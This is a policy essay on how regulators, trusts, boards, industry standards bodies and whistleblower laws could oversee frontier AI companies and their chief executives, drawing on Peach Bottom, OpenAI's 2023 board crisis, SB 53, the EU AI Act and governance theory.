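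In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission could keep the plant closed until it trusted the management, so it did not need to dismiss the head of the owner, Philadelphia Electric. In early 1988 an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, told the company's directors that senior management was at fault. The president resigned and the chief executive retired early. The first of the two reactors restarted in 1989.

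Peach Bottom shows how a regulator's power over an activity can lead to a change of leader. The closed plant cost its owner money every day, which gave the directors and investors a reason to want new management. At OpenAI in 2023, investors had the opposite interest, because their money was at risk if Altman left. A regulator that could suspend OpenAI's licence until the board could rely on its chief executive might have changed that.

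An AI regulator would have less expertise to draw on than the nuclear regulator had in 1987. By then engineers had decades of experience with reactors and knew what an alert operator should be doing. AI developers still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. An AI company could also try to avoid a licensing law by training its next model in another country, whereas Philadelphia Electric could not move its reactors abroad. To prevent this, the law would have to cover sales to local customers as well as local training.

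Nuclear licensing can also be slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but that is still longer than the useful life of many AI models. An AI regulator would therefore need to approve a company's general procedures in advance and reserve detailed review for large increases in capability.

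### What the laws of California, New York and the EU allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require approval before training or release and has no provision for stopping a model. A company that expects a new model to earn $100 million a week would lose as much from a one-week delay as from 100 maximum fines.

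How much SB 53 achieves will also depend on how officials use it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law matter for AI rules well beyond the state. If officials examine whether a company's framework is any good, the company will have to treat it as more than a document to publish. But SB 53 does not let officials reject a model on the grounds that the framework allows too much risk.

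New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the new version dropped the ban. It sets up an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, but it does not give the department the kind of power over AI executives that regulators have over bankers.

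Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable ones. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

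| Law | Can it remove an executive? | Can it stop a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, on the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release a model, so even the EU's power is not a licensing power. The Commission has to find a problem and then act. It also has little power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, and withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop sales elsewhere. But Europe is a large market, so the threat of losing it could influence what a company builds for customers everywhere.

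### Can an American state require a licence?

No federal law stops a state from licensing AI developers. In 2025 Congress considered barring most state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid.

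A company could challenge a state's rules in court, arguing that a licence requirement overburdens interstate commerce or that a ban on publishing a model restricts speech. Courts have not settled either argument for frontier models. A state law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it regulated models offered to the state's residents than if it claimed authority over all training in the country.

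The next Congress could change the law. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter in *AI*. But Trump would have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

### From the licensing plans of 2023 to Amodei's plan

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Congress passed neither plan. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

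The idea came back in 2026 with Anthropic as its main supporter. In June Amodei argued that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which have binding safety rules. Anthropic also proposed fines that would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Companies would find these fines much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's.

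*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states get ahead and delay AI's benefits.

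Parekh gives the fullest account of how the plan would work. Companies would have to assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they licensed, would look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

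Amodei would limit the pace of AI development by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without good enough safeguards. In September he had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but he now prefers the threshold because companies could then move faster by improving their safety. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even if it posed no immediate danger.

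The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports in an earlier issue that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 and 60 days gives a fair idea of how much less a company will slow down when its rivals don't have to.

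None of the published principles would let a regulator remove a chief executive. If Anthropic trained a forbidden model, the regulator could stop the model, but the trust and the board would still decide what happened to Amodei. A finding by the regulator that he had broken the law would give them strong evidence to show employees and investors.

### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

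His point about fixed costs is sound but limited. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but only 0.05% for one that earns $40 billion. The large company may gain, because the cost keeps smaller rivals out. Amodei's willingness to accept the rules therefore does not prove that they are harmless to competition.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this burden by covering only the most capable models. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company adapting a small model for its accounts department would not need a licence. A start-up about to catch up with the leaders is a harder case, because the rules would begin to apply just as it became a serious competitor. The government could pay for the start-up's tests but could not excuse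 it from them, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models may leave some dangerous ones unregulated, but covering them all would make Sacks's objection much stronger. A capability threshold would handle this better than a revenue threshold, if someone can test the models cheaply.

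Two parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge of capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that states should be "free to go further in most areas" and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted a friendly regulator would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect it from lawsuits if it followed the federal rules.

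Anthropic's position on state rules has changed since June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let a federal law replace state rules on the specific safety functions the federal law covered, while leaving subjects such as child safety to the states. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum in "most areas". That leaves some room for exceptions, and a company's lobbyists would probably concentrate on them.

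Capture can also happen after a law has passed. A new agency would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies or hope to. Higher pay for staff, a waiting period before they can return to the industry and published reasons for each decision would help. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Timothy Noah accepts the need for regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. His objection is a reason for Congress to seek other advice when writing the rules, but it does not show that the companies' proposals are wrong.

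Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Courts could enforce this without an agency approving models, and small companies with safe products would pay little. But victims can sue only after a disaster, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A chief executive has little reason to fear a larger bill if a smaller one would already bankrupt the company. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, which seems better for harms that money cannot repair.

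### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in Reason magazine.

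A ban leaves a regulator less room to give in to a company than a licence does, because the regulator has no application to approve. But a ban depends even more on how the law defines the AI it covers. Reason's main objection is that the listed traits would make some of today's AI illegal. If that is right, the regulator would have to choose between shutting down products already in wide use and ignoring parts of the law.

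The bill has not passed and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Reason also reports that one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. That ban would overlap with Amodei's speed limit, but Amodei would let the work continue after a wait.

### An industry-run standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so they now intend to go ahead without the government.

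One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. In the late 2010s it barred roughly 350 to 500 people a year. It can do this because federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the case.

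Membership in the planned AI body would be voluntary, no public agency would oversee it, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards. A member that disliked a decision could presumably leave. The body could discourage dishonesty if customers and insurers came to expect its approval. It could bar a chief executive only if the companies signed contracts giving it that power, and three companies that control such a body could also agree to weaken it.

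Industry bodies sometimes act against their own members, as the nuclear institute did at Peach Bottom. But the commission had already closed the plant, and the other nuclear companies feared that one member's accident would lead to tighter rules for all of them. AI companies may share that fear, but they do not yet have a regulator that can shut them down if the industry body fails.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about a voluntary start. They point out that banking supervision also began with an agreement among the banks, which the law later made binding. The White House could follow the same course with the voluntary accord it reached with six AI companies in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*,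 officials were considering whether to give it legal force.

So far they have not done so, and one of the accord's signatories has opposed the standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against it. If Meta stays out, the new body will have no authority over Zuckerberg, whom Meta's board cannot remove against his will.

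## How an outside body learns what insiders know

A trust, a foundation and a licensing agency must all judge a chief executive mostly on information from the executive's own company. An agency can demand documents and a trust can ask for a briefing, but neither knows what to ask for unless someone inside the company gives it a reason to look.

Independence can make it harder for an outside body to learn what insiders know. Outsiders who owe the chief executive nothing are more willing to act on bad news, so the chief executive has more reason to keep it from them.

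### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Directors both advise and supervise a chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models the conflict between these two jobs. A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also closer supervision. An independent board supervises most closely, so the chief executive has the most reason to withhold information from it. Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is friendlier to management, because it learns more.

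Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 from losing control of a decision. If telling a friendly board everything raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive talks. With a strict board, if the chance rises by 40 points, the expected loss is 16 and the chief executive keeps quiet.

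The problem may be worse at an AI company, because trustees from outside the field have little technical advice to offer managers in return for candour. Anthropic's trustees can help with other things, such as economic policy and relations with Washington. Paul Christiano can give OpenAI's managers technical advice they might want.

A friendly board may hear more from a chief executive, but it is a poor remedy if the worry is that the chief executive is dishonest, because someone willing to mislead the board runs less risk in doing so.

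### When closer scrutiny gains nothing

Trustees can investigate for themselves instead of waiting for the chief executive to talk, but this has a drawback too. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets it out in a model of a superior and a subordinate. The superior can always reverse the subordinate's decision, but won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

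In an AI company, the trustees are the superior and the executives are the subordinate. They must choose among several projects, some so bad that anyone who cannot tell the projects apart would rather do nothing. The trustees have probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the executives have probability e.

If the trustees are informed, they pick their own best project, which is worth 1 to them. If only the executives are informed, the trustees accept the executives' proposal, which is worth 0.7 to the trustees on average. If nobody is informed, nothing happens and the value is 0. The trustees' expected value is

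E + (1 − E) × e × 0.7.

The table uses illustrative numbers to compare light scrutiny with close scrutiny.

| | Light scrutiny | Close scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trustees are informed (E) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the executives are informed (e) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The trustees make their own choice | 20% | 50% |
| The executives' proposal goes through | 64% | 20% |
| Nobody knows enough, and nothing happens | 16% | 30% |
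| Expected value to the trustees | 0.648 | 0.640 |

Under close scrutiny, the trustees make their own choice two and a half times as often but end up slightly worse off. The full model also counts their time and effort as a loss, which would make close scrutiny look even worse.

The executives know less in the second column because they have less reason to find out. Working out which project is best benefits them only if the trustees don't then replace it, and the chance that the trustees leave it in place has fallen from 80% to 50%. How far the executives' effort would fall is an assumption. If it fell in proportion to that chance, e would drop to 0.5 and the trustees' value would rise slightly, to 0.675. Close scrutiny leaves the trustees worse off only if e falls below about 0.42.

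The result also depends on how closely the executives' wishes match the trustees'.

| Value to the trustees of the executives' choice | Light scrutiny | Close scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.392 | 0.560 |

Close scrutiny is worthwhile whenever the value of the executives' choice is below about 0.68. The case for leaving executives alone therefore holds only if they can mostly be trusted, and trustees considering dismissing a chief executive usually no longer believe that.

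Aghion and Tirole also limit their argument to decisions where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where everyone already knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking makes people behave better. Lying about whether a model has passed a safety review is wrongdoing of this kind. But heavy supervision can discourage work such as choosing which research to pursue or how to make a model safer. Trustees could sensibly check closely for false statements and skipped procedures while leaving most research decisions alone.

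The same model covers a decision to share information that would make the trustees' own investigation easier. An executive gains from sharing it only if

β > e,

where β is what the trustees' best project is worth to the executive, as a fraction of the executive's own favourite. If β is 0.7, an executive with an 80% chance of being informed does better to keep quiet, while one with a 40% chance does better to share. The people who know most therefore have the least reason to help. By contrast, an executive whom nobody can overrule loses nothing by sharing, so a purely advisory body may hear more than a powerful one.

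Time pressure also gives executives more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a superior checks a proposal less carefully when the product will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life. Fried told Gioino that needing the trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Trustees who feel pressure to move fast may approve a launch after only a quick look.

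### Outside directors at American companies

Both models predict that outsiders will do badly where they cannot easily find out what is going on. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this at American companies in *When are outside directors effective?*. After companies added outside directors, performance rose if outsiders could easily learn about the business and fell if they could not.

Researchers had struggled to measure this because companies choose their own boards, and a company in trouble may add outsiders in response. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 helped solve this problem by requiring every listed company to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. Companies without one had to change their boards whether or not they were doing well.

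The sample and effect sizes here come from an early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), and the published figures may differ. The draft covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, 36% of which did not meet the new rule in 2000. By 2005, those companies had raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others had. The researchers measured how hard it was to learn about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed and how wrong those forecasts were.

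| Effect of a 10-point rise in the share of outside directors | Information is cheap | Information is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return on assets | Up 2.9 percentage points | Down 3.9 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q, which compares market value with assets | Up 19% | Down 31% |
| Share returns, 2000 to 2005 | 88% higher | 69% lower |

The researchers found no clear average effect across all companies, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The estimated effects on share returns are so large that their direction is more reliable than their exact size. Where information was easy to get, the estimated effect on return on assets was only about a sixth as large without the correction for companies choosing their own boards.

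Bowen and Taillard give another reason to be careful about replacing experienced directors. When new rules required more independent directors, some companies had to bring in new people, while others could reclassify directors whose ties to the company had ended long enough ago. Return on assets at the companies that had to replace directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to those that could keep them. Anthropic's trust had little experience of this kind to draw on at the listing, because half its members were new.

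These studies also measure financial results, not safety. But information about a frontier AI company is clearly hard for outsiders to get. Stock analysts now follow Anthropic, which will make its revenue easier to predict, but they will not be able to tell the trustees much about an unreleased model.

### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's outside directors say Altman kept important things from them. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Former directors also testified at the Musk trial that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but his lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, so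 the verdict does not settle whether Altman deceived the board.

The complaint about ChatGPT is probably the weakest. OpenAI expected little from the product, which used a type of model it already sold, so managers may not have thought the board needed to hear about the launch. False information about safety processes is more serious, because directors cannot oversee a review if they don't know which models have been through it.

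Harrison Dupré reports Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about a safety review. An outsider would have struggled to catch such a falsehood, because doing so required knowing both what Altman had told her and what OpenAI's lawyers thought. A chief technology officer could find out, but a part-time director reading board papers probably could not.

The directors got their best evidence from senior staff. In an October 2025 deposition for the same lawsuit, Sutskever said the independent directors had asked him to write his 52-page memo about Altman. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the complaints go away if he knew about them.

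Sutskever also said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. This qualifies Adams and Ferreira's conclusion, since their model concerns what the chief executive reveals. A more independent board may hear less from the chief executive and more from employees, who are the better source if the chief executive's honesty is in question.

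Evidence from unhappy colleagues has its own problems. Sutskever acknowledged that he had passed on second-hand claims without checking them with the people involved. Murati held Altman's job for a weekend after his dismissal, so a sceptic could question her motives as well. The directors dismissed Altman without letting him answer the memo, so they lost the chance to find out which parts he could explain.

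When Sutskever and Murati changed sides, the directors still had the screenshots, but no senior insider would publicly vouch for them. The directors also lost their best source on the state of the company. A board would normally ask its interim chief executive whether the staff were likely to stay, but Murati, who held that post, was already working to bring Altman back.

A body planning to dismiss a chief executive could guard against this by getting signed statements and checking the main claims with people uninvolved in the complaint. It could also agree beforehand on what it may publish if a witness withdraws. It would still depend on people who have to keep working at the company, and who may decide, as Sutskever did, that saving the company matters more than the complaint.

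### The channels open to outside bodies now

Trustees, committee members and regulators have several ways to learn about a company in December 2026. Most of them depend on its management.

| Channel | Who controls the flow | What can stay hidden | In a conflict with the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings and launch notices for Anthropic's trustees | Management | Anything management leaves out | Briefings may continue but become less useful |
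| Directors whom Anthropic's trust elects | Management at first, though directors can demand records | Anything nobody wrote down | Strong legal right, but slow to enforce |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Management, which briefs it | Problems that management has not reported or noticed | The chair keeps access to the commercial board's meetings and papers |
| Employees' reports under SB 53 or EU rules | The employee | Anything the few informed employees don't report | Works best here, since the company may not block it |
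| Evaluators inside the company | The company, unless a law gives them access | Models and records outside the agreed scope | The company can end a voluntary arrangement |

### Anthropic's trustees and their directors

Anthropic briefs its trustees and gives them advance notice of launches. The trust's Class T share also entitles it to notice of some actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice does not give the trustees a right of consent, so they cannot stop a launch by objecting to it. If they have enough time, they can ask questions and raise the matter with the directors they elected. They might be able to get a second opinion on a model's test results in two weeks, but not in two days.

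The directors have much broader rights to inspect company records than the trustees. Under Delaware law, a director can inspect any records reasonably related to the job, and can go to court if management refuses. The trust is technically a shareholder, but shareholders can usually inspect only formal documents, such as board minutes, and must first show a proper purpose.

It is less clear how much the directors may tell the trustees. Directors normally have to keep company information confidential. Delaware courts have sometimes let a director share it with the shareholder who put them on the board, but Anthropic's private agreements may have their own rule. If the directors cannot share what they know, the trustees might have to decide whether to replace a director without seeing the records the director relied on.

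A court case over records takes weeks, even on Delaware's fast schedule, so directors who expect a conflict should ask for regular reports while relations are good. The chief executive would see a sudden request for a year of safety records as a sign that something was wrong.

Anthropic also has an internal route for complaints. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, employees could anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer in charge of the policy. Complaints about the officer's own conduct would go to the board. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, became that officer in 2024. An employee with evidence against Dario Amodei, another founder, might hesitate to send it to him.

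Even so, Anthropic has described such a role in more detail than its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which in other industries gives directors information that does not depend on the managers being audited.

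Anthropic also had the highest total score, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. A trustee reading such a framework cannot easily tell whether management has broken it. The scores cover written promises, not what companies do, so a company with good habits but a vague framework would score badly.

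### OpenAI's committee

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that company leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major new models. The committee would also get regular reports on current and future models, including how they behaved after release. Leadership therefore decides what goes into the briefings, and a committee with few or no staff of its own has little chance of finding anything left out.

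The agreement with California's attorney general gives Kolter access to the commercial board's meetings and papers, so Altman could not simply stop inviting him during a dispute. But Kolter gets only what the board receives. OpenAI's staff needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to the company's models, so he could not have learned of the connection from board papers any sooner.

Kolter and Christiano both do AI research, so they can partly make up for this by asking for a particular test result and noticing if the answer doesn't fit. Anthropic's trustees would find that harder.

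The overlap between OpenAI's two boards also helps the Foundation learn about the commercial company, though it makes the Foundation less independent. The nine people who serve on both boards can, as directors, inspect the company's records, and they know its business from regular meetings. Gioino says Altman selected the current board. If that is right, he may be more open with it than he was with the 2023 board, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. OpenAI's Foundation is therefore better placed than Anthropic's trust to learn about a problem, but probably less inclined to act on it.

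### Employees who report to the authorities

California's SB 53 lets employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns without going through the chief executive. The company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

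SB 53's protection applies when an employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. A trustee is none of these, so an employee who took evidence directly to Anthropic's trust would have no clear protection, even though the trust has the power to change the board. An OpenAI employee who went to Kolter would also lack clear protection.

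Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months, but withhold each report from anyone accused of wrongdoing in it. This would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, because it lets a complaint about the chief executive reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law does not entitle them to the reports. Anthropic could easily fix this by agreeing to send them copies.

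The law would not cover many complaints. It would leave out most of an AI company's employees, who do not work on safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. Much of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, which may be damaging but is not a catastrophic risk. Murati's allegation about the safety review comes closer, particularly if skipping the review broke a framework the company had published.

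European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. A company that punishes someone after a report has to prove it had another reason. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure website since November 2025. But a researcher in San Francisco dismissed by an American company could hardly rely on a European court to get the job back.

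The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, and Meta has refused to sign the code. But an American employee cannot easily enforce a promise made to the Commission.

Employees can also lose money by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a report can still lower the value of the employee's own shares.

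Anthropic's listing gives its staff further protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. An employee who knows that the company has misled investors about a model's dangers could have legal protection and a financial reason to speak.

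Authorities can keep the evidence an insider gives them even if the insider later changes sides, as Murati did at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's directors lacked that advantage. If she had given her screenshots to California's attorney general, whose office already supervised the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the office could also have questioned other witnesses under oath. But that would have taken months, which was too long for a board that had only a weekend.

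### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts who work within a company can see test results as they arrive, talk to researchers and ask why a planned test did not happen, so they do not have to wait for an employee to risk speaking out. OpenAI has begun letting four outside groups do this, and Amodei wants a law that would put evaluators inside every frontier company.

When outside evaluation is voluntary, the company decides what the evaluators see. It chooses them, defines the scope of their work and can decline to renew their contract. It may also control what they publish. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the report. Readers had no way to check whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

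The trust or foundation learns something new only if the evaluators report to its trustees as well as to management. These reports could give the trustees the technical knowledge that most of them lack. The trust could also hire the evaluators itself, with money from the company, so that a chief executive could not end their contract in the middle of a dispute.

Researchers who know that an evaluator will read every message may also write less down or avoid experiments that could look bad, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. Limiting evaluators to reviewing test results, incident records and compliance with the company's own rules would reduce this problem, but they would then miss a private conversation like the one Murati described.

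A law could set the terms that a contract leaves to the company. American bank examiners, some of whom work full time at the largest banks, can see any record they ask for, and obstructing them is a crime. Under a similar law, a chief executive would have no right to dismiss an evaluator over a disagreement.

People who work at a company every day can also become too close to it. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but her secret recordings showed colleagues reluctant to challenge Goldman. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though each would need time to learn how the new company works.

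Evaluators and whistleblowers also find different things. The nuclear regulator had its own inspectors at Peach Bottom, but it learned from a tip that the operators were sleeping on duty. Evaluators at an AI company would be more likely to find a flawed test than a chief executive's false statement to a colleague. To learn about the false statement, they would need employees willing to talk to them.

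## By what right an insulated body or a government decides

Even a trust that knew everything the staff know would have to justify its authority to decide. Anthropic's four trustees have great influence over who runs the company. Its models may affect people everywhere, but almost none of those people helped choose the trustees. An elected government can justify its authority more easily. But in February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

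Legitimacy can mean that a body's decisions are rightful, or that the people who must live with them accept them as rightful. A body can have either kind without the other. OpenAI's directors may have been right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but most of the staff never accepted the decision.

### Four grounds for authority

A body can claim authority because people consented to it, because it follows a fair procedure, because it is competent, or because it gets good results. A procedure is fair if the rules for choosing the decision-makers favour nobody, both sides get a hearing, and someone can correct mistakes.

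Consent, fair procedures, good results and competence are each insufficient alone to justify authority. Consent binds only those who gave it, so a shareholder can agree to risk money but cannot agree to a disaster on a stranger's behalf. Fair procedures can produce terrible decisions. Results come too late to settle who should decide today. The philosopher David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not give someone authority over them.

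| Who decides | Consent | Fair procedure | Competence | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selecting trustees | From shareholders and staff who knew the terms | They have no money at stake, but choose each other | Varies, and depends on what the company tells them | No publicly known case of Anthropic's trustees opposing its management |
| Founders | From shareholders and staff who knew the terms | They may have to judge a friend or themselves | High | Commercial success, which is weak evidence about safety |
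| Employees | From each other, if they vote | A ballot can be fair, but outsiders have no vote | High on technical facts and on how managers behave | They brought Altman back, and people still dispute whether that was good |
| Investors | From each other, under the company's rules | Votes follow money | Good on finances, weak on model safety | They punish losses quickly, but often ignore harm to outsiders |
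| Elected government | From one country's voters | Elections, public laws and courts | Depends on the agency | Strong in aviation safety, mixed elsewhere |

Only the elected government can claim any consent from the general public, and only within its own country. An American model may affect people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections.

### Dahl's objection to rule by guardians

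In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl examines the oldest rival to democracy, rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. He calls it guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's ideal city. Its defenders argue that passengers do not vote on how to land a plane, and that governing, which is harder than flying, should also be left to experts.

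Dahl replies that people who rely on an expert normally keep the final say. A patient can refuse an operation or find another surgeon, but people under guardians have given up that choice.

He also doubts that anyone has the expertise guardians would need, because public decisions depend on values as well as facts. Suppose researchers agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and would speed up medical research by five years. Their training helps them estimate both numbers, but it does not make them better than a nurse or a bus driver at judging whether the gain is worth the risk.

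Even wise guardians may start to serve themselves, and the public then has no peaceful way to remove them. If they sit on an insulated trust, staff and investors cannot remove them either.

But Dahl's objection applies equally to chief executives. Voters did not choose Altman or Amodei either, so abolishing a trust would leave the public with one guardian instead of several. A trust also governs only one company, which staff and customers can leave. That defence is weak for people who never dealt with the company but are harmed by its models.

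Elections do not fully solve the problem. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had in effect already handed nuclear strategy to guardians, since voters and most legislators had little part in it. He later proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year with expert help. Such an assembly would be far too slow to judge each new model, but it could advise on how much risk is acceptable, and trustees or regulators could then apply its answer.

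### Tucker's conditions and the example of central banks

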